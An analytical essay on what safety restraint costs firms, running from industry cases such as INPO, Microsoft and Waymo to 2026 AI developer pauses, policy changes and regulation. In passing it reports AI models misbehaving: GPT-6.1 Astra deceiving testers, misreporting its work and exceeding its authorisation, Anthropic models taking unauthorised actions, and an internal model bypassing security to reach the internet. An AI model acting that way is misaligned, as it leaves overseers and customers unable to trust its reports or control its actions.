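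Demand changed over the following decades as buyers learned more about crashes. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed deaths on the design of cars as well as on drivers, and Congress passed a vehicle safety law the next year. Seat belts were required in cars sold in the United States from the 1968 model year (The Henry Ford, *Occupant Wearing Seat Belt, 25 MPH Barrier Collision*). From the late 1970s, the government also published crash test results. By 1996, buyers could compare two models' ratings before visiting a showroom, instead of having only the manufacturer's word that its cars were safer, as Ford's buyers had in 1956.

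### Microsoft's halt in Windows development

In 2001, two computer worms called Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The company then stopped most work on new Windows features while about 8,500 people took security training and searched existing code for flaws.

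Gates told customers in July that Microsoft had expected the halt to last 30 days. It took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, which was about $12,000 for each person involved and roughly 0.35% of the company's $28.4 billion revenue that year. The $100 million probably covers mainly employees' time and leaves out any sales that Microsoft lost or postponed because Windows Server 2003 came out later. That product had already been delayed several times, so the halt explains only part of its lateness.

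Windows was still unsafe after this work. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw that also existed in Windows Server 2003, so the reviewers had missed it. Microsoft then moved many programmers from the next version of Windows, Vista, to a large security update for Windows XP, which it released for free in 2004. Vista didn't reach consumers until 2007. Security was one of several reasons for that delay, which may have cost Microsoft far more than the original halt.

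Microsoft kept more than 90% of the market for desktop operating systems, and its revenue grew to $32.2 billion in the year after the halt. Its customers couldn't easily leave, because their programs ran only on Windows. This protected Microsoft both while it paid for security and in the earlier years when it neglected security. Large customers' complaints probably influenced Microsoft more than the immediate threat of losing them.

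In 2004, Microsoft began requiring security reviews during the development of its main products. Cisco and Adobe later adopted similar processes. Microsoft's requirement was harder to abandon than a one-time halt in development because it applied to every release and didn't depend on the chairman's attention.

### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo and Cruise both developed driverless taxis and, for a time, operated in the same city, so they can be compared. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016 and later forecast that it could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

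On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise hadn't at first shown officials the part of the video where the car dragged her.

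Cruise, which had been expanding into several other cities, halted its driverless cars everywhere. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Rapid expansion was only part of the reason. A human driver caused the first collision. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed what followed on poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. If Cruise had expanded just as fast but disclosed everything on the first day, it might have kept its permits or regained them sooner.

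Waymo's caution cost it years of fares. It raised about $11 billion from its parent company and other investors between 2020 and 2024, mostly before it had much revenue. By February 2026 it was providing about 400,000 rides a week and had raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. At an average fare of $20, those rides would bring in around $400 million a year. Investors were therefore betting on Waymo's future, and it had not yet shown that its approach was profitable.

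Passengers and regulators could see some of the benefit. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25 million miles. Waymo had an interest in the result, but an insurer also has a reason to get such numbers right. Still, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

Rivals have copied some of Waymo's caution. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began removing the employee from some cars the following January. Tesla's cars are cheaper because they rely on cameras and leave out the laser sensors that Waymo uses. If cameras prove safe enough, Waymo will have paid for unnecessary equipment. Amazon's Zoox opened a service in Las Vegas in September 2025. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week that October, so Waymo was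 not the only company operating at a large scale.

### Which conditions made restraint last?

| Case | What firms gave up | Could buyers see the benefit? | Did rivals follow? | What enforced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Staff time and some spending on plants | They could see membership but not performance | Firms with most of the industry's output joined | Peer pressure, with outside audits from 2005 |
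| INPO | Fees, staff time and some independence | No, the grades were secret | Every utility with a nuclear plant joined | Other utilities, the insurer and the NRC |
| Ford | Parts and advertising space | They could see the features but not how well they worked | Chevrolet offered similar options quietly | Nothing outside Ford |
| Microsoft | Two months of work and over $100 million | Mainly through later attacks | Some software firms did, years later | Management, then a company rule |
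| Waymo | Years of fares | Partly, through crash records | Some did, but Cruise expanded faster | State permits and patient investors |

Restraint lasted longest where somebody with good information could punish a firm for abandoning it. Buyers didn't need that information. Nuclear utilities' customers never saw INPO's grades, but the insurer did, and the NRC could close a plant. Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care, likewise argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial checks. The disappointing results of certification suggest that the checks have to cover performance, such as how much a plant pollutes, as well as procedures.

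The careful firms could also afford the cost. Microsoft's customers could not easily switch, utilities faced little competition, and Waymo had a rich parent company. A small firm without these advantages might have run out of money before it benefited from its caution. A product team with a thin profit margin is closer to that small firm's position than Microsoft was.

Self-restraint also seems to work better when unsafe conduct harms the firm itself. A nuclear accident can destroy the owner's plant, and the operator of an unsafe taxi can lose a permit. Responsible Care may have worked better for accidents than for pollution for the same reason.

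With only five cases, any of these patterns could be a coincidence. The cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 20 careful firms and 20 careless ones enter a new market. Ten of the careful firms run out of money before many people have heard of them, and five of the careless ones fail after a well-known accident. A history of the famous cases would contain ten careful successes and five careless failures, although 15 careless firms survived and only ten careful ones did.

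One forgotten failure in the driverless car industry is Argo AI, a rival of Waymo and Cruise that Ford and Volkswagen funded. It closed in October 2022 when its backers withdrew, although it had no accident as notorious as Cruise's.

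## What has restraint cost AI developers, and how have they changed?

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up training time, product launches or customers for safety in 2026. Neither ran short of money the way Argo AI had.

| Date | Developer | What it gave up | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pentagon business | It refused to allow mass surveillance or weapons without human oversight |
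| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training | Security and monitoring had to improve |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Several weeks of some training | Its models had taken unauthorised actions |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its tasks and misreported its work |
| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | At least six weeks of training its next model | It wanted better security and alignment first |

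In the same year, Anthropic withdrew its strongest safety pledge, partly because competitors were not slowing down.

### OpenAI's pause and cancelled release

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work, so other research waited longer.

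Sixteen days later, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Despite the pause, the company claimed that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It offered Astra only to businesses at first so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, which postponed some sales.

OpenAI planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have handled harder tasks with less human help. On September 28 it confirmed that it wouldn't release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model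 was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation.

Customers would have disliked these faults too, because a company that gives an AI agent access to its files needs the agent to keep to its task and report honestly. OpenAI therefore gave up sales of a product that might have damaged its reputation, a smaller sacrifice than withholding one that works well. It also had other new products to sell, having launched two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

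OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives some idea of what OpenAI lost in between. GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 on the index, which combines several AI tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59, with Claude Fable 5.2, also from Anthropic, further ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which put OpenAI second. If GPT-6.1 Astra had scored halfway between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, it would have roughly matched Gemini and Opus but still trailed Fable.

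So the cancellation may have deprived OpenAI of a few weeks near the top of the rankings. Its effect on revenue is harder to judge. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, which could reflect stronger competition, lower running costs or both. In December, Fortune reported claims that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating. The cancellation could have contributed to that, but so could better models from Anthropic and Google.

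Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security measures and accessed the internet. Lotz adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Neither has published an estimate of the sales it lost.

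### Anthropic drops its pledge to stop

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities, in September 2023. The company pledged to halt the training of any model that crossed a danger threshold until it was sure the model was safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The revised policy separates the company's own goals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic describes its own goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" (The Greek Courier, 2026) and grades its own progress towards them.

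According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is unusually direct evidence that competition changed a developer's safety rules. Anthropic's expectation that stopping would leave the field to less careful rivals was enough to change them, without the company having to lose customers first.

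A pledge to stop demands little of a developer until a model gets close to the threshold. Then the developer has to decide whether to keep the pledge, and outsiders can see how seriously it was meant. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argues that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he prefers this to pretending that the old system worked, but regrets losing the commitments. Anthropic had treated breaking them as a serious step, and he thinks that led to safer conduct and helped persuade others to adopt similar policies.

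A non-binding goal can still have some effect. If Anthropic publishes a target and misses it, employees and journalists can ask why. But the company can then change the target, as it did with the pledge.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week, Anthropic refused to relax a different restriction. Its usage policy barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on February 24, but they reached no agreement.

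On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, the deal leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

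Anthropic sued in March, with mixed results. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case. On September 3, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Semafor.

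The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion in February. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because companies that work for the military might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives told the court that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026.

Anthropic's sales still grew quickly. By early April its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, more than twice the February rate. The day after the government's announcement, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Some people probably chose it because of the dispute, but a day of downloads is weak evidence of lasting demand. Most of the revenue growth came from businesses, many of which wanted Claude for programming, so Anthropic might have grown faster without the ban.

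The dispute is this period's clearest case of a rival taking business that a developer had refused on ethical grounds. Besides switching suppliers, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing, which ordinary customers can't do. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might not have survived.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's first training pause of the year got less attention than OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on September 2 that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions. It had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

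The second pause was not a response to an incident. On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It wanted to protect the models' parameters better and improve their alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports several other measures:

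- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve, which delayed some launches.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.
- After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on better models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but a smaller share of the American lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei put at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

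The delay may set Anthropic back less than this suggests. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving researchers to safety was a real loss, but said that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn. If so, Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI may hardly change, though both could lose ground to Google.

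Suppose the next model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year. If the six-week training delay pushed back its release by the same amount, and the company never recovered those sales, it would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue. Customers who keep paying for the current model and upgrade later would reduce that loss.

The more the new model would speed up research, the more the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back. If the model makes researchers 20% faster than the old one, two weeks without it sets them back by about 2.3 days of work at the new speed. If it doubles their speed, the setback is seven days. The setback is therefore small now if AI adds little to research, and it grows as AI does more of the research. A wait would also become most useful at that point, because a flawed model could otherwise influence its successor before anyone noticed.

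### What investors and recruits thought

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This shows that a developer known for caution can raise that much money. It doesn't show what investors thought of the November delay, because Amodei announced it 11 days after trading began. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra just before Anthropic's first day of trading. Lellouche (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra et Sol*, suggests that the launch may have been a small attempt to unsettle Anthropic.

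The share price provides slightly better evidence. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, and the price fell below that within a week. By December 4, four days after the announcement, it was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. The news didn't cause a lasting collapse. But newly listed shares can move sharply for many reasons, and investors may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic had a powerful model coming.

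Investors also give developers a reason to hurry. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Leading developers will have to earn a return on their share, which means improving their models and keeping customers from moving to cheaper open-weight ones. A company that has just raised $81 billion can withstand a six-week delay more easily than most, but it also has many new shareholders who expect growth.

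Most of the evidence on recruitment comes from Amodei (2026), who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of its responsible practices. This is plausible, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. But Anthropic also offers high pay, valuable shares and the chance to work on leading models. Separating these causes would require knowing how many candidates turned down a better-paid job elsewhere because of a particular safety practice.

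### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful developer can improve the whole industry in three ways, and recruitment is central to his argument. Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. They may also adopt its practices to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. And the detailed risk assessments that Anthropic publishes help the public oversee AI developers.

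Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. According to Amodei, once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Safety is then less of a competitive disadvantage for the company that acts first, because it attracts good staff, and rivals have a selfish reason to follow.

The industry has copied Anthropic in some ways. OpenAI published its own framework for dangerous abilities three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Semafor compares OpenAI's limited release of GPT-6 Astra to Anthropic's earlier restrictions on Mythos. But similar behaviour doesn't prove imitation. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own that month, so each company had its own reason to pause training that summer.

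Amodei accepts that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to race to the top on safety, and that it draws rivals into both races. He considers even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them makes up for the lost time.

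Suppose that without Anthropic, developers would build superintelligence in 2032, with a 20% chance of disaster before counting the benefit of safety research done after 2030. Anthropic's example improves their practices enough to cut that risk to 15%, but the extra competition brings the date forward to 2030. If the two lost years of research would have cut the 20% risk to 12%, the world would have been better off without the faster race. If they would have cut it only to 18%, Amodei's strategy is better.

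Mowshowitz also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully, so they disagree partly about how much influence a company loses by being second. Moonshot, which wasn't in the lead, showed restraint on a small scale by removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but there is little sign so far that rivals have followed.

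Another weakness is that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about its safety practices even if they don't. Rivals would then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. Mowshowitz raises this concern but thinks the effects are usually good. Rivals could improve safety for a while because of the false impression, but they would lose interest if they adopted a practice and still couldn't hire the people they wanted.

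Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The best-known example is its 2022 decision not to release an early version of Claude. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the leader in consumer chatbots. Anthropic released its first public chatbot the following March. The delay may have been a large sacrifice, but nobody knows whether an earlier Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. Anthropic later did well by selling mainly to businesses, so the delay didn't keep it out of the market.

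### When a rival lowers its safeguards

Some safety policies allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

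Anthropic's policy had included a similar clause since October 2024, well before the February revision. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

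The reasoning is sound for one developer but less so for several. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 1% chance of a major attack each year, and four others then remove their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk to 1.8%. The condition that a developer must stay safer than its rival doesn't prevent this. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and the careless developer scored 20, another developer could drop from 80 to 21 and still meet the condition.

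A matching clause can also discourage carelessness. In the simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han, starting safely and then copying the rival was the best strategy when the risk of a setback was highest. A developer gains less from cutting safety if it knows its rivals will do the same. But the clause discourages cuts only if the developer expects to keep competing with those rivals and they can see what it has done. Outsiders can see that a model rarely refuses requests, but they can't see that its developer skipped a week of internal tests.

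Anthropic's revised policy ties its restraint to its lead over rivals. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario posted on LessWrong, describes an appendix under which Anthropic would delay development until it either had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk or had used up its lead. In the scenario, the company has a two-month lead, so the rule would allow at most about two months of delay. If a rival were only a week behind, it would allow about a week, however serious the danger.

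The November delay fits this pattern. Anthropic had the top-ranked model when it announced the delay, so it could slow down without immediately falling behind. Slowing down only when ahead may be the most a company will do alone, but it gives the least protection when competition is closest.

OpenAI has not publicly said that it used its matching clause to release any of the Astra models, and in August 2026 it instead slowed Astra's development. But a clause can affect decisions even if a company never invokes it, because managers who know they may lower a standard later might invest less in meeting it now.

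### Shorter tests and models kept inside the company

Competition can weaken a safeguard even when the written policy stays the same. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure.

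Shorter tests aren't always worse, since software can now run many checks that once needed people, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less testing. But a tester with six days is less likely than one with six months to find a problem that takes weeks to discover. OpenAI partly reversed the trend in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results.

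Developers can also use a risky model only inside the company, instead of releasing it or losing all its benefits. Axios reported on November 24 that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. A company that does this loses sales but can still use the model to write code and design the next one. A pause in releases may therefore slow the company's customers more than its research.

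Holding models back for internal use could make competition between developers harder to see. If Anthropic held back a model and OpenAI suspected that the model was speeding up Anthropic's research, OpenAI would have a reason to hold back its own strongest model and use it for research too. Product teams would notice only that new models came out less often, while the gap between the models developers had and the ones they sold could grow.

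Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that breaks out of its test environment or from thieves who steal its parameters. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards against critical risks during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies to internal research. Both rules add work or delay to internal use, and competitors would find it hard to detect if a company dropped them.

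### The cost of too little safety at Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters and companions. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots and that the product did not adequately protect children. Other families later brought similar cases.

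In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the Florida case to proceed. That October, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle the Florida case and several others on undisclosed terms. On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy.

The lawsuits probably made Character.AI's finances worse. It had to pay lawyers, settle claims and turn away some of its users, and investors had reason to fear more cases. But the company's problems had started earlier. In August 2024, two months before the first suit over a death, Google hired both founders and some of their research staff in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, which included a licence to the company's technology. Most of that money went to investors and staff rather than building the product. Character.AI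 then gave up developing its own large models.

It also earned little from each user. In 2025 it had about 20 million monthly users and expected its revenue to reach a rate of about $50 million a year, or $2.50 per user, which had to cover computing power and staff. A single $5 million settlement would use up a year's revenue from two million users. With so little revenue per user, the company could have failed even without lawsuits, especially as larger developers offered free chatbots that could also play characters.

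The users Character.AI eventually gave up provide a rough estimate of what earlier restraint would have cost. The company said that fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18. If minors brought in as much revenue per user as adults, excluding them from the start would have cost at most $5 million a year at the 2025 revenue rate. The cost might have been higher, because some children lie about their age and teenagers may have helped make the service popular. Even so, it could easily have been less than the lawsuits cost.

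Character.AI's bankruptcy created another conflict over safety, because the company's assets included users' private chats. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to selling them. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of its 2023 valuation. The sale still needed court approval, and the company said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

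Google had been a defendant in the same lawsuits and helped settle them. It could pay its share from the profits of a huge business, while Character.AI depended on one product.

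## Can shared rules or shared costs remove the disadvantage?

Anthropic's six-week delay would put it at less of a disadvantage if OpenAI and Google had to wait as well. In the worked example with 1,000 customers, a safeguard cost a firm $3,740 a year when no rival adopted it, but $800 when every rival did and prices rose. Governments have begun to write common rules for AI developers, but so far these mostly equalise the cost of paperwork, which is a small part of what careful developers give up.

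### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

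OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published such frameworks before any law required it, so the extra cost to them is probably small. If the work takes ten people who cost $400,000 each a year, it costs $4 million a year. That is 0.8% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, and about 0.01% for one earning $30 billion.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that tests for six months and one that tests for six days can both comply, as long as each follows its own framework. A developer that chooses to wait therefore still bears the cost of the delay.

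SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, because the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking a commitment in their framework. The fines were probably not why Anthropic replaced its pledge to stop with non-binding goals less than two months after the law took effect. The company gave competition as its reason, and at the time it earned $1 million in less than 40 minutes.

### The EU AI Act

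The EU's law covers many more firms, including product teams. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that the law bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

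| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or of children |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate |

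A law postponed the last two dates by 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have applied.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A firm that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by late October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Governments also had competitiveness in mind. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Council, where member states vote on EU laws, as calling the change a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

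Postponing a duty is reasonable if firms can't tell what it requires. In Stern's study of medical devices, approval became about six months faster once the FDA had published guidelines. But the EU's delay penalises firms that prepared on time, because a rival that did nothing can now sell for another 16 months without paying to comply. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) instead criticises the delay for leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

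### What compliance costs in Europe

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A Korean news report (송, 2026) gives about €29,300 per system per year. That figure probably comes from a 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues, which estimated €29,277 for a system worth about €170,000 at a firm not already doing any of the required work. The largest items were accuracy and robustness, at about €10,700, and human oversight, at about €7,800. A firm that already tests its product carefully would have much lower additional costs.

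The same study estimated that a firm without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A company with 20 high-risk products can spread that cost over all of them, but a start-up with one product can't.

Even the smaller sum, €29,300 for compliance work, would take almost 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns €300,000 a year from one high-risk system. A competitor that earns €30 million a year from a similar system would spend 0.1%. Applying the same rule to both firms can therefore favour the larger one, as with the GDPR.

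The EU AI Act binds foreign firms that sell AI systems in the EU, as the law firm Cooley notes, so a French start-up doesn't have to compete at home with an American one that skips the checks. The French start-up has no such protection in other countries, where its rivals may have spent on features the money it spent on checks.

### A law that makes leading developers wait

Neither law tells a developer how long to wait before it uses a new model. Amodei's November essay proposes a US federal law that would. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The new outline goes further, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

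- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- The government or licensed outside testers would test models, with the power to block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
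- A company couldn't train or deploy a model above certain levels of ability unless its safety and security had kept up.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of investor pressure. The gap also suggests how much longer a developer is willing to wait if its rivals must do the same.

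A developer could still sell the new model during the wait, so it would lose research time rather than revenue. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 14 days, the setback is 10 to 15 days if the model makes researchers 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if it doubles their speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That speedup is relative to using no AI, and one new model should add less, so for now the setback is probably closer to 10 to 15 days.

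The definition of a "much more capable" model would determine which developers have to wait. Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If the law did the same, a developer that caught up with the leader wouldn't have to wait. Suppose the leader is 90 days ahead and each wait sets it back 30 days. Its lead would shrink to 60 days after one new model and 30 after two. A rule that covered every developer near the frontier would prevent this. Developers could also try to avoid the wait by making a series of improvements, each too small to count.

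### Would the rules protect the largest developers?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also said it wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

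Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small developers most. The point about custom models is weaker, because the outline covers only companies at or near the frontier. If Congress kept that limit, a bank that adapts a small model to sort invoices would be exempt. The drawback is that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and customise, as VandeHei and Allen note.

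Safety rules that apply only above a threshold are hardest on challengers that reach the frontier before they have the revenue of the companies already there. Some challengers might stay just below the threshold, as some French firms stay at 49 employees to avoid regulations that begin at 50.

Congress could ease the burden on challengers by paying for the evaluators through a levy on developers' revenue. At 0.1%, a developer with $30 billion in revenue would pay $30 million, and one with $100 million would pay $100,000 for the same evaluation. Developers would also no longer hire their own evaluators.

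### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Safety advocates complained that it would bind developers too loosely.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

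In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft required outside evaluations, but evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". An evaluator that causes little trouble is more likely to get hired again, even if its fee is fixed.

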